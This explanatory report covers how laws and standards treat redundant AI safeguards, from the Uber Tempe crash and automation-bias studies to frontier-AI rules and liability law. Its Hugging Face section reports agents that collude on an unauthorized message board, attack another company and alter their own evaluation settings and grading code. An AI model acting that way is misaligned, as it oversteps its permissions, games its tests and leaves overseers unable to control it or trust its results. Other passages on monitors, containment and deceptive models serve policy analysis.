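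Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified a match. Article 12 doesn't mention overrides, but the water detector's provider could decide to log when a valve is reopened.

The Act contains no bypass rule, but a provider can fill most of this gap through the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges deployers to follow. For example, the instructions could require the water company to limit any bypass of the detector to four hours and to take hourly laboratory samples during the bypass.

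### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by American investigators at the NTSB, describes how Uber had removed or weakened several safeguards until the car depended on one operator.

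The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Uber's own system could brake, but with restrictions. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within the system's braking limits, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

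About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator let the company run more cars.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change | Is looking down |
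| 1.2 | Recognises the emergency and suppresses braking | Is looking down, until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). The operator was the last safeguard, but spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards their phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

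The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time. The report also lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

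Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre also recreated the crash on a test track, where the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

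Under rules like those in IEC 61511, Uber would have had to show that something adequately replaced the Volvo's braking. Uber relied on a human operator instead, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The operator could have prevented the crash only by spotting the pedestrian without the system's help. The design also failed the first condition for controllability in TS 8200, because the car did not alert the operator when it recognised the emergency.

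The technical conflict was real, but Uber resolved it before resuming testing in December 2018 by changing its radar frequencies and working out with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

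The operator's behaviour was extreme, but the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. Operators also detect failures less well when failures are rare. Making an AI system more reliable can therefore weaken its human backup.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with a flight simulation in which people steered, managed fuel and watched an automated engine monitor. People detected 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring was their only task, which counts against Uber's decision to give one person two jobs.

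Other experiments resemble the oversight in Article 14 more closely, because a person reviews an output that looks normal. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
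|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A reviewer who corrects 20% of an AI system's mistakes reduces them by a factor of only 1.25, and one who corrects 46% by a factor of about 1.9. HSE's factor of up to 10 applies to an operator responding to an alarm, but these radiologists had no alarm. Not every wrong category is a missed cancer, so the percentages would overstate the harm. But the reviewers' accuracy depended heavily on whether the AI was right, so they were clearly not an independent second channel.

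Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect with language models in a 2025 experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive either correct advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors could ignore the advice. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included errors. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

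Legal scholar Melanie Fink draws on this kind of evidence in an analysis of Article 14. HumanXAI (2026) summarises the analysis as saying that automation bias and limited human attention significantly reduce how effective oversight can be. The legal duty still has value, because a reviewer who catches a quarter of the mistakes prevents some harm. But given these limits, a provider should measure how many mistakes reviewers catch before counting review as a safeguard.

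### Can training, time and better interfaces help?

Defenders of human oversight reply that experiments often test people under poor conditions. Better training, more time and better interfaces help, though each has limits.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues used a flight simulation to test whether training or a second person reduced errors. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from the automation, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. Noticing unreported problems is the more important skill when a detector wrongly reports clean water. Two-person crews made as many of both kinds of error as people working alone. This is a reason for caution about Article 14's two-person check, although the crews worked together and the Act requires separate verification.

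Extra time also has mixed value. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence, which helped them reject wrong suggestions. The method helps less with the AI's high-confidence mistakes, because those cases don't get the extra time. It also can't help when a car detects the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Interface design may be the most practical option for decisions that can wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such as making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendation did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An employer who adopts one should expect complaints and requests to switch it off, and needs a rule for who may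 approve those requests.

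## Must frontier AI developers have more than one safeguard?

None of the main rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sets a minimum number of safeguards or requires their failures to be independent. The EU's Code of Practice is the most demanding, because companies that sign it must test whether their safeguards work, even when someone is trying to defeat them. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state requires the plan to include several layers of protection.

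### What counts as a second safeguard?

The safety functions of a general-purpose model are mostly software. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and running agents, restrict who can use the most capable versions, and prepare shutdown procedures.

Each safeguard protects against only some hazards. Suppose a developer worries about a customer who wants help with a biological weapon, and about an AI agent that attacks another company's computers without being told to. Refusals, filters and access limits may all hinder the customer. But the agent may be running in the developer's own laboratory before release, where there are no customers to vet and engineers may have reduced its refusals to measure what it can do. If only a monitor is left to catch the agent, that monitor is a single point of failure, even though the developer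 has five safeguards in total.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down. The redundancy that keeps a service running when one server fails also makes the service harder to stop. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and cut off their computing resources. These layers can't all serve as backups for each other, because stopping an agent usually depends on detecting it first.

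### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 Code of Practice, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the chapter's lead drafters had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can choose not to follow the Code and show that it complies with the Act in another way. Enforcement of the underlying legal duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

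Companies that sign the Code must implement "appropriate" safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust against people trying to get around them. The Code lists eight examples, such as filtering, refusal training and staged access, joined by "and/or", so a company could in principle rely on one. The list doesn't include a way to stop agents that are already running, although loss of control, which includes losing the ability to shut a model down, is one of four risks every signatory must assess.

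A company that relies on one safeguard has to test it more thoroughly, because the depth of testing must match how much the decision to accept the risk depends on that safeguard. Testers have to consider whether it works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled it, and how likely it is to become less effective. Similarly, a single channel in the taxiing aircraft has a stricter performance target.

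The developer must also include a safety margin in case its mitigations fail. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests. The developer could assume in its risk estimate that the filter blocks only 90% in practice, or it could add a second filter. Either approach would account for the uncertainty, but only the second filter would provide redundancy. Unlike the single-failure criterion for reactors, the Code does not require the model to remain safe after the complete loss of any one safeguard.

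Signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. If layered safeguards become normal across the industry, a company with only one might have trouble showing that it is appropriate. The Code could therefore indirectly lead companies to adopt redundant safeguards, depending on what other companies do and how the Commission interprets it.

The Code's cybersecurity rules are more specific. To prevent a model from being stolen or copying itself out of the company's systems, signatories must meet a list of security objectives. The Code lists measures for meeting them, including encryption, access controls, isolated environments, and tools that detect intruders. Signatories can replace a listed measure only with another that achieves the same objective. In practice this produces several layers of protection, though the Code does not require the layers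 to fail independently. These rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

The Code's independence requirements apply to people. Outside evaluators with no financial or management ties to the company must normally test the model. The company can skip this if the model is similar in safety to an earlier one, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. The executive who monitors risk can't run the research or product work that creates it. An outside evaluator may notice that two filters share a weakness, but the Code doesn't specifically require anyone to look for shared weaknesses.

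### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the force of law but contains fewer technical requirements. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including mitigating catastrophic risks, using third parties to check whether mitigations work, and managing the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The section does not require any specific safeguard, so a developer could comply by describing a single safeguard and operating it as described.

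The duty to comply can still make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer promises in its framework that two separately built filters will check every answer about dangerous biology, it breaks the law if it drops one filter and leaves the promise in place. It could instead amend the framework and publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days. But a developer that had promised only "suitable mitigations" could drop the filter without amending anything. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although customers and journalists can notice the vagueness because the frameworks are published.

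Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits of these promises from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers still have to report to what extent they involved third-party evaluators, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks.

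New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers the same ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them, so they have less room to be vague. A new state office can also make rules, so New York's requirements could later become more specific.

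Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so these fines are small for them, and the risk to their reputation may matter more.

### The companies' own frameworks

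Some companies have promised more than these laws require. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as protection against misuse. But a principle is a weaker commitment than a condition for releasing a model, so it matters how the companies' frameworks are worded.

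Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a series of defensive layers for models that could substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, with each layer designed to catch misuse that had got past the one before. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, with an internal advisory group reviewing the evidence. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework called for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the mitigations had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

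Anthropic's approach prescribes part of the design, while the other two set performance goals. None of the three 2025 texts sets a limit on how often layers may fail together, so a developer could count two filters built on the same model as two layers. Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the 2025 wording no longer binds it.

### The federal key practices of October 2026

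The US government's most specific advice on the subject is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. It uses the new federal term "super intelligence" for AI and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) adds that the guidance applies especially to models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. Developers are most likely to have only one working safeguard for these models.

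The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls, and staff who are ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence, and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with those affected, notifying government and informing the public |

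In the introduction to the first stage, the agencies name defence in depth as one of the established cybersecurity practices they build on. The technical controls form several layers. Developers limit what agents can access, restrict how agents communicate with each other, route necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate the agents' activity. They also test these controls with humans and AI before relying on them.

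The practice on validating monitors addresses a gap in many of the other documents. A monitor that has silently stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, as with latent failures in aircraft. Validation can reveal such a failure, but it doesn't provide a second monitor. The agencies also advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. A designer who follows this advice would not let containment depend on a single setting being correct.

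More guidance may follow. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed areas for future work, including resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

| Document | Several or independent safeguards? | Evidence that they work? | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Not required for safety, but several security measures are | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Voluntary commitment |
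| SB 53 | No | The developer describes its approach and summarises its assessments | Binding |
| RAISE Act | No | Same, with the approach described in detail | Binding from January 2027 |
| Company frameworks (2025 versions) | Layers in Anthropic's, no fixed number in the others | Yes, mostly judged by the company | SB 53 binds large developers to their current versions |
| Federal key practices | Several layers recommended | Testing controls and validating monitors recommended | Voluntary |

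### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these rules might work in practice. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

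The central failure in METR's account was therefore that the isolation between agents broke down. Isolation is a safeguard that other safeguards depend on. If agents can't communicate, a monitor or an operator may be able to handle one agent's misbehavior as a single event. If they can communicate, one agent's plan can spread to hundreds of others, which makes the message board a common cause of failure. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, but this made little difference because the other 700 carried it out.

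Agents also gained access to the system used to evaluate them. OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in "AI #195" (November 2026). The incident matters for every rule that relies on evidence, because if an agent can change the test, a developer may lose both a safeguard and the means of finding out that the safeguard has failed.

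California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The allegation is unproven, but it raises the question of how much protection is enough, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", and Axios reports that the company overhauled its response system afterwards.

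At the time of the attack, SB 53 required large developers such as OpenAI to describe how they manage the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. It did not require them to isolate agents or to have a backup if isolation fails. The EU Code lists sandboxes, but mainly as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. It also lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk that signatories consider. The federal key practices deal directly with communication between agents, but the agencies published them three months after the attack.

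The definitions of a reportable incident also differ. Under the federal practices, the attack would count as a "control incident" because agents took significant, uninstructed actions that compromised the operator's controls. The RAISE Act might not have required a report even if it had been in force. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The EU Code would probably require a signatory to report the attack within five days if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

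### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Better isolation would contain a misbehaving agent, whereas alignment techniques aim to make the model behave well. Dung and Mai ask whether a developer can treat several of these techniques as independent layers. In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent.

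As with hardware channels, a rare shared cause can account for most failures of the whole set. If some condition defeats all ten techniques at once in 2% of cases, they protect less well than one technique that fails 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them: high costs that tempt developers to skip the technique, very high or suddenly increasing capabilities, models that only pretend to be aligned, collusion between models, broad misbehaviour that emerges from narrow training, tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform, and good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations. Their table gives these results:

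| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a human judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter a model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
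| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are relatively cheap and fit into the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven conditions. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Poor generalisation to new situations threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

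One reply is that the comparison leaves out many safeguards developers use. Dung and Mai deliberately excluded monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from the safeguards compared. An access limit, for example, doesn't depend on how well a model generalises. The reply is weaker for a monitor that is a language model, since language models often share mistakes.

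Another reply is that techniques with a common weakness may still fail on different occasions. In this analysis, a failure mode is only a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deceptive models, yet one might catch a deception that the other missed. Knight and Leveson's programs also shared faults, and voting still reduced failures. The table therefore can't be used to estimate a correlation or a beta factor.

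Dung and Mai's ratings are also judgments, which they call exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The result also depends on which techniques were chosen, because three of the seven are variations on training from feedback and would be expected to share weaknesses. This is a good reason not to rely on the exact counts, but those three are close to what companies use, so the warning about combining them still applies.

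The analysis is more useful for choosing which technique to add. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear weakness, poor generalisation, so they could complement each other if researchers can get debate to work in practice. A technique that fails more often can be the better choice if its failures are independent of the existing technique's. Suppose the existing technique fails in 10% of cases. If a second technique fails in 5% of cases, all of them cases where the first also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If it instead fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, that chance is 2%.

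## Which safety decisions are left to developers?

Developers make most of the design decisions behind a safety function. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 fix none of the nine decisions compared below, and the AI Act only limits four of them. IEC 61508 limits more, but still lets an organisation decide how much risk is tolerable. Supporters of this freedom argue that developers know their systems best, while critics reply that developers bear only part of the harm. Product liability and negligence law can make them pay for more of it after an accident, though both leave gaps.

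### Is there a safety function at all?

EU law gives the provider a say in whether its product has a safety function. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose. AI that serves only non-safety goals, such as convenience or efficiency, does not fulfil a safety function.

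Suppose a firm sells the water company a model that sets the chlorine dose, and advertises it as a way to save chemicals. That description gives the model no safety function, but the amended Act also treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Too little chlorine could make people ill, so the model would still qualify, although the provider is the first to judge what a failure could do.

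### Nine decisions compared

In this table, "fixed" means the document gives the answer, and "bounded" means it limits the possible answers. "Record" means the developer decides but must record the decision, and "open" means the document sets neither a limit nor a specific duty to record the decision. The entries for the three voluntary texts apply to a company that has chosen to follow them.

| Decision | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act | IEC 61508 |
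|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a backup | Open | Record | Bounded | Bounded, and fixed at SIL 4 |
| How different the backup must be | Open | Record | Record | Bounded |
| What counts as the safe state | Open | Record | Record | Record |
| The threshold that triggers it | Open | Record | Record | Record |
| How fast it must act | Open | Record | Record | Bounded |
| Who can stop the system | Record | Record | Bounded | Record |
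| Who can switch off the protection | Record | Record | Open | Bounded |
| How often to test it | Open | Record | Bounded | Bounded |
| How much residual risk is acceptable | Record | Record | Bounded | Record, then a fixed failure target for each SIL |

The ISO/IEC 42001 column has the same entry in every row because the standard regulates how a company makes and documents decisions about risk, whatever the decision is.

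IEC 61508 limits the time between tests but leaves the choice within that limit open. The chemical plant's single channel has an undetected dangerous failure rate, λ, of two per million hours. Its average probability of failure is λT/2, where T is the time between tests. SIL 2 requires this to be below 10⁻², so T can be anything below 10,000 hours, or just under 14 months. The AI Act requires testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, but has no formula that links the test interval to a level of risk.

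None of the four documents limits the trigger threshold, although it can matter as much as a second channel. Suppose the water detector closes the valve when it calculates at least a 50% chance of contamination. At that threshold, it misses 1 contamination in 100 and closes the valve needlessly twice a year. Lowering the threshold to 20% might reduce the misses to 1 in 250 but cause 20 needless closures a year. Under all four documents, the developer can decide whether the fewer misses justify the extra closures.

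### Should developers have this much freedom?

The argument for developer discretion is that AI systems differ too much for one design rule, that technology changes faster than committees can write standards, and that developers know their own systems better than any regulator. If all three claims are true, developers are in the best position to choose safeguards.

AI systems differ, and Ebers (2024) criticises the AI Act for not classifying risks case by case. Ebers also argues that some of the Act's main provisions regulate too much in some areas and too little in others. The variety of systems is mainly a reason not to prescribe a design, and a performance rule does not prescribe one.

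Variety is a weaker reason to let developers set their own risk tolerance. Suppose two similar towns buy contamination detectors from different providers. The first town's provider accepts missing one in 100 contaminations, and the second town's accepts missing one in 1,000. People in the first town face ten times the risk of an undetected contamination, although nothing about their water supply justifies the difference and nobody consulted them about it.

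Standards are also slow to develop. The EU's harmonised standards for the AI Act missed their deadline, and TR 5469 had no adequate method for its most difficult class of AI. But the problem of shared failures changes much more slowly than the technology. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that separately written programs fail together, and programs written by AI did the same 40 years later. A law can also refer to the state of the art, as the AI Act does. A measure can then become expected once competent developers commonly use it, so a residual risk that is acceptable in 2027 might not be in 2030, even if nobody amends the law.

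Flexible rules also make it easier for a company to comply formally without making its product safer. It can write "single relay, risk accepted" in its risk register and still pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. It can also choose measurements that make its product look good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates.

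Such rates can hide large differences in risk. In one example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share it did not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 90,000 requests

hate and toxicity: (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 1 in 15,000 requests

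By this estimate, users would get a harmful answer about six times as often in the second category, even though the two refusal rates look almost equal.

Developers usually know the most about their own code, training data and past failures, but they may know less about the hazards. In the same review, 81% of the benchmarks tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and just 34% came with an explanation of which risks were left out.

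Khlaaf argues that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what they intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the intended behaviour could cause. For example, a self-driving car has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would stop it from changing lanes if that would force another driver to brake at more than two metres per second squared. A developer that tested only the first requirement, however thoroughly, could miss lane changes that endanger other people.

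The amended AI Act also requires the original provider of an AI system to share information if another company turns the system into a high-risk one. The provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This does not apply if the provider clearly ruled out such a use.

### Who pays for the harm?

Even a developer that knows all the risks may choose too little protection if others bear most of the harm. Suppose the town's water becomes contaminated once every ten years on average, and each contamination that gets through causes €50 million of harm. With the AI detector alone, which misses 1 in 100, the expected harm is

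0.1 × 0.01 × €50 million = €50,000 a year

Running the old alarm in parallel would reduce the annual harm from €50,000 to €2,500 if the two fail independently. If the alarm costs €30,000 a year, society would be €17,500 a year better off.

Now suppose the provider would have to pay for the alarm, and that it is a small firm with €10 million in assets and insurance. Since it can't pay more than a fifth of the €50 million, the alarm saves it at most €9,500 a year in expected compensation. The firm would be at least €20,500 a year better off without the alarm. It might still install one for fear of losing customers, but a monopoly supplier or a firm close to bankruptcy would worry less about that.

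### When is a residual risk acceptable?

The AI Act requires residual risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't define the word. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this requirement would be unworkable if regulators read it narrowly, and preferred the European Parliament's proposal to base the judgment on what is reasonable. The final text replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" but left out Parliament's reasonableness test for residual risk, so it is unclear how far providers may take cost into account.

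One possible reading is that a provider must add a safeguard only if it costs less than the harm it avoids. Another borrows a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the provider must add the safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The strictest reading ignores cost altogether. The table shows the most that the water detector's provider would have to spend on a second alarm each year, taking "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the harm avoided:

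| Reading | Alarm fails independently | Alarm shares half of the AI's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost must be below the harm avoided | €47,500 | About €24,000 |
| Cost must not be grossly disproportionate | €142,500 | About €71,000 |
| Anything technically feasible | No limit | No limit |

The €30,000 alarm would be compulsory under every reading if its failures were independent of the AI's, but under the first reading the provider could leave it out if it also missed half of the cases the AI misses. A provider that wanted to avoid the expense would therefore have a reason to emphasise how similar its two channels are.

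The first reading fits the Act's aim of supporting innovation, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "technically feasible", which doesn't mention cost. The strictest reading conflicts with proportionality, a general principle of EU law. A court may therefore adopt something like the middle reading, but no court appears to have decided the question yet.

Commentators also disagree about whether a provider can count an AI system's benefits against its risks. EU law on medical devices weighs a device's risks against its benefits to patients. By that logic, a detector that misses 1 contamination in 100 could be acceptable in a town that had no protection before, but the same miss rate would be unacceptable in a system that only made a pleasure boat more convenient to steer. Ebers lists the lack of such a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's problems. Others think the word "acceptable"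 is broad enough to allow it.

A calculation in euros also doesn't show who bears the risk. In the earlier example, the robot's network missed 20% of wheelchair users but about 1% of people overall. A provider could find the average acceptable, but the Act also protects fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Fixing the problem may require data about disabilities, and the 2026 amendments allow providers to use such sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary.

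### Should standards bodies decide instead?

A harmonised standard could define what is acceptable, but its writers would then be making a value choice. How many missed contaminations a town should tolerate is partly a moral question, and standards committees consist mostly of unelected technical experts. Nolte and colleagues note that standard-setting traditionally involves stakeholders such as providers, so the companies that would pay for a second channel can help decide whether they need one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call for guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

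This criticism applies much more to a standard's judgments about acceptable risk than to its technical methods. A committee of engineers is well suited to explain how to measure a miss rate or test for common causes of failure, but it has no special authority to decide how many misses are too many, or whether a risk to wheelchair users is worth a saving for everyone else.

The planned European standard, EN 18228, may let providers decide how much residual risk is acceptable. According to the German engineering association VDE, the provider assesses the overall residual risk and may not sell the system if that risk is unacceptable. A general standard could hardly set one threshold for water detectors, exam software and credit scoring, so providers will probably have to defend their own thresholds to regulators and courts.

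### Product liability

Liability law takes effect after an accident, but the prospect of paying compensation can influence how developers design a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* updates product liability law and treats software, including AI, as a product. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which date from 1985.

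Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If its purpose is to prevent damage, courts also consider its failure to do so. So if the network in the robot's vision system misses a crouching worker, the maker's well-documented decision to accept that risk is no defence in itself.

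Under the directive, a court can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its hazard analysis, once a claimant has made a plausible case. An entry reading "single relay, risk accepted" would show that the maker knew about the weakness. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence would not help with a relay, because engineers have known for decades that relay contacts can weld together.

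Vague safety rules make it harder for claimants to prove a defect. Courts presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If the AI Act required a second channel, showing that the product lacked one would be enough to trigger the presumption. Because providers "may" use redundancy but don't have to, the claimant must argue that the whole system was not resilient enough, or rely on another presumption, such as the one for technically complex cases.

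The directive entitles people to compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money. The directive does not entitle companies to compensation, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after the attack by OpenAI's agents.

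In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in legal claims involving AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing and before a product goes on sale. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring such rules back.

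### Negligence and published standards

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts often treat a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves, even if the standard is voluntary. A robot maker that followed IEC 61508 could use its calculations and test records to show that it was careful. If it had followed only NIST's framework, it could show that it had considered the risks, but that would be little evidence of whether one relay was enough.

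Following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that relied on a single safeguard could lose a case even if all its competitors did the same.

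The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, he wrote that an owner is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the probability, P is the reduction. The second alarm at the water plant costs €30,000 and avoids €47,500 of expected harm if it fails independently, so leaving it out would be negligent by this test. The firm's limited assets don't affect the result, because the formula counts everyone's losses.

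Although TR 5469 is only a technical report, a claimant could cite its advice on diversity in court to show that the danger of similar models failing together was well known.

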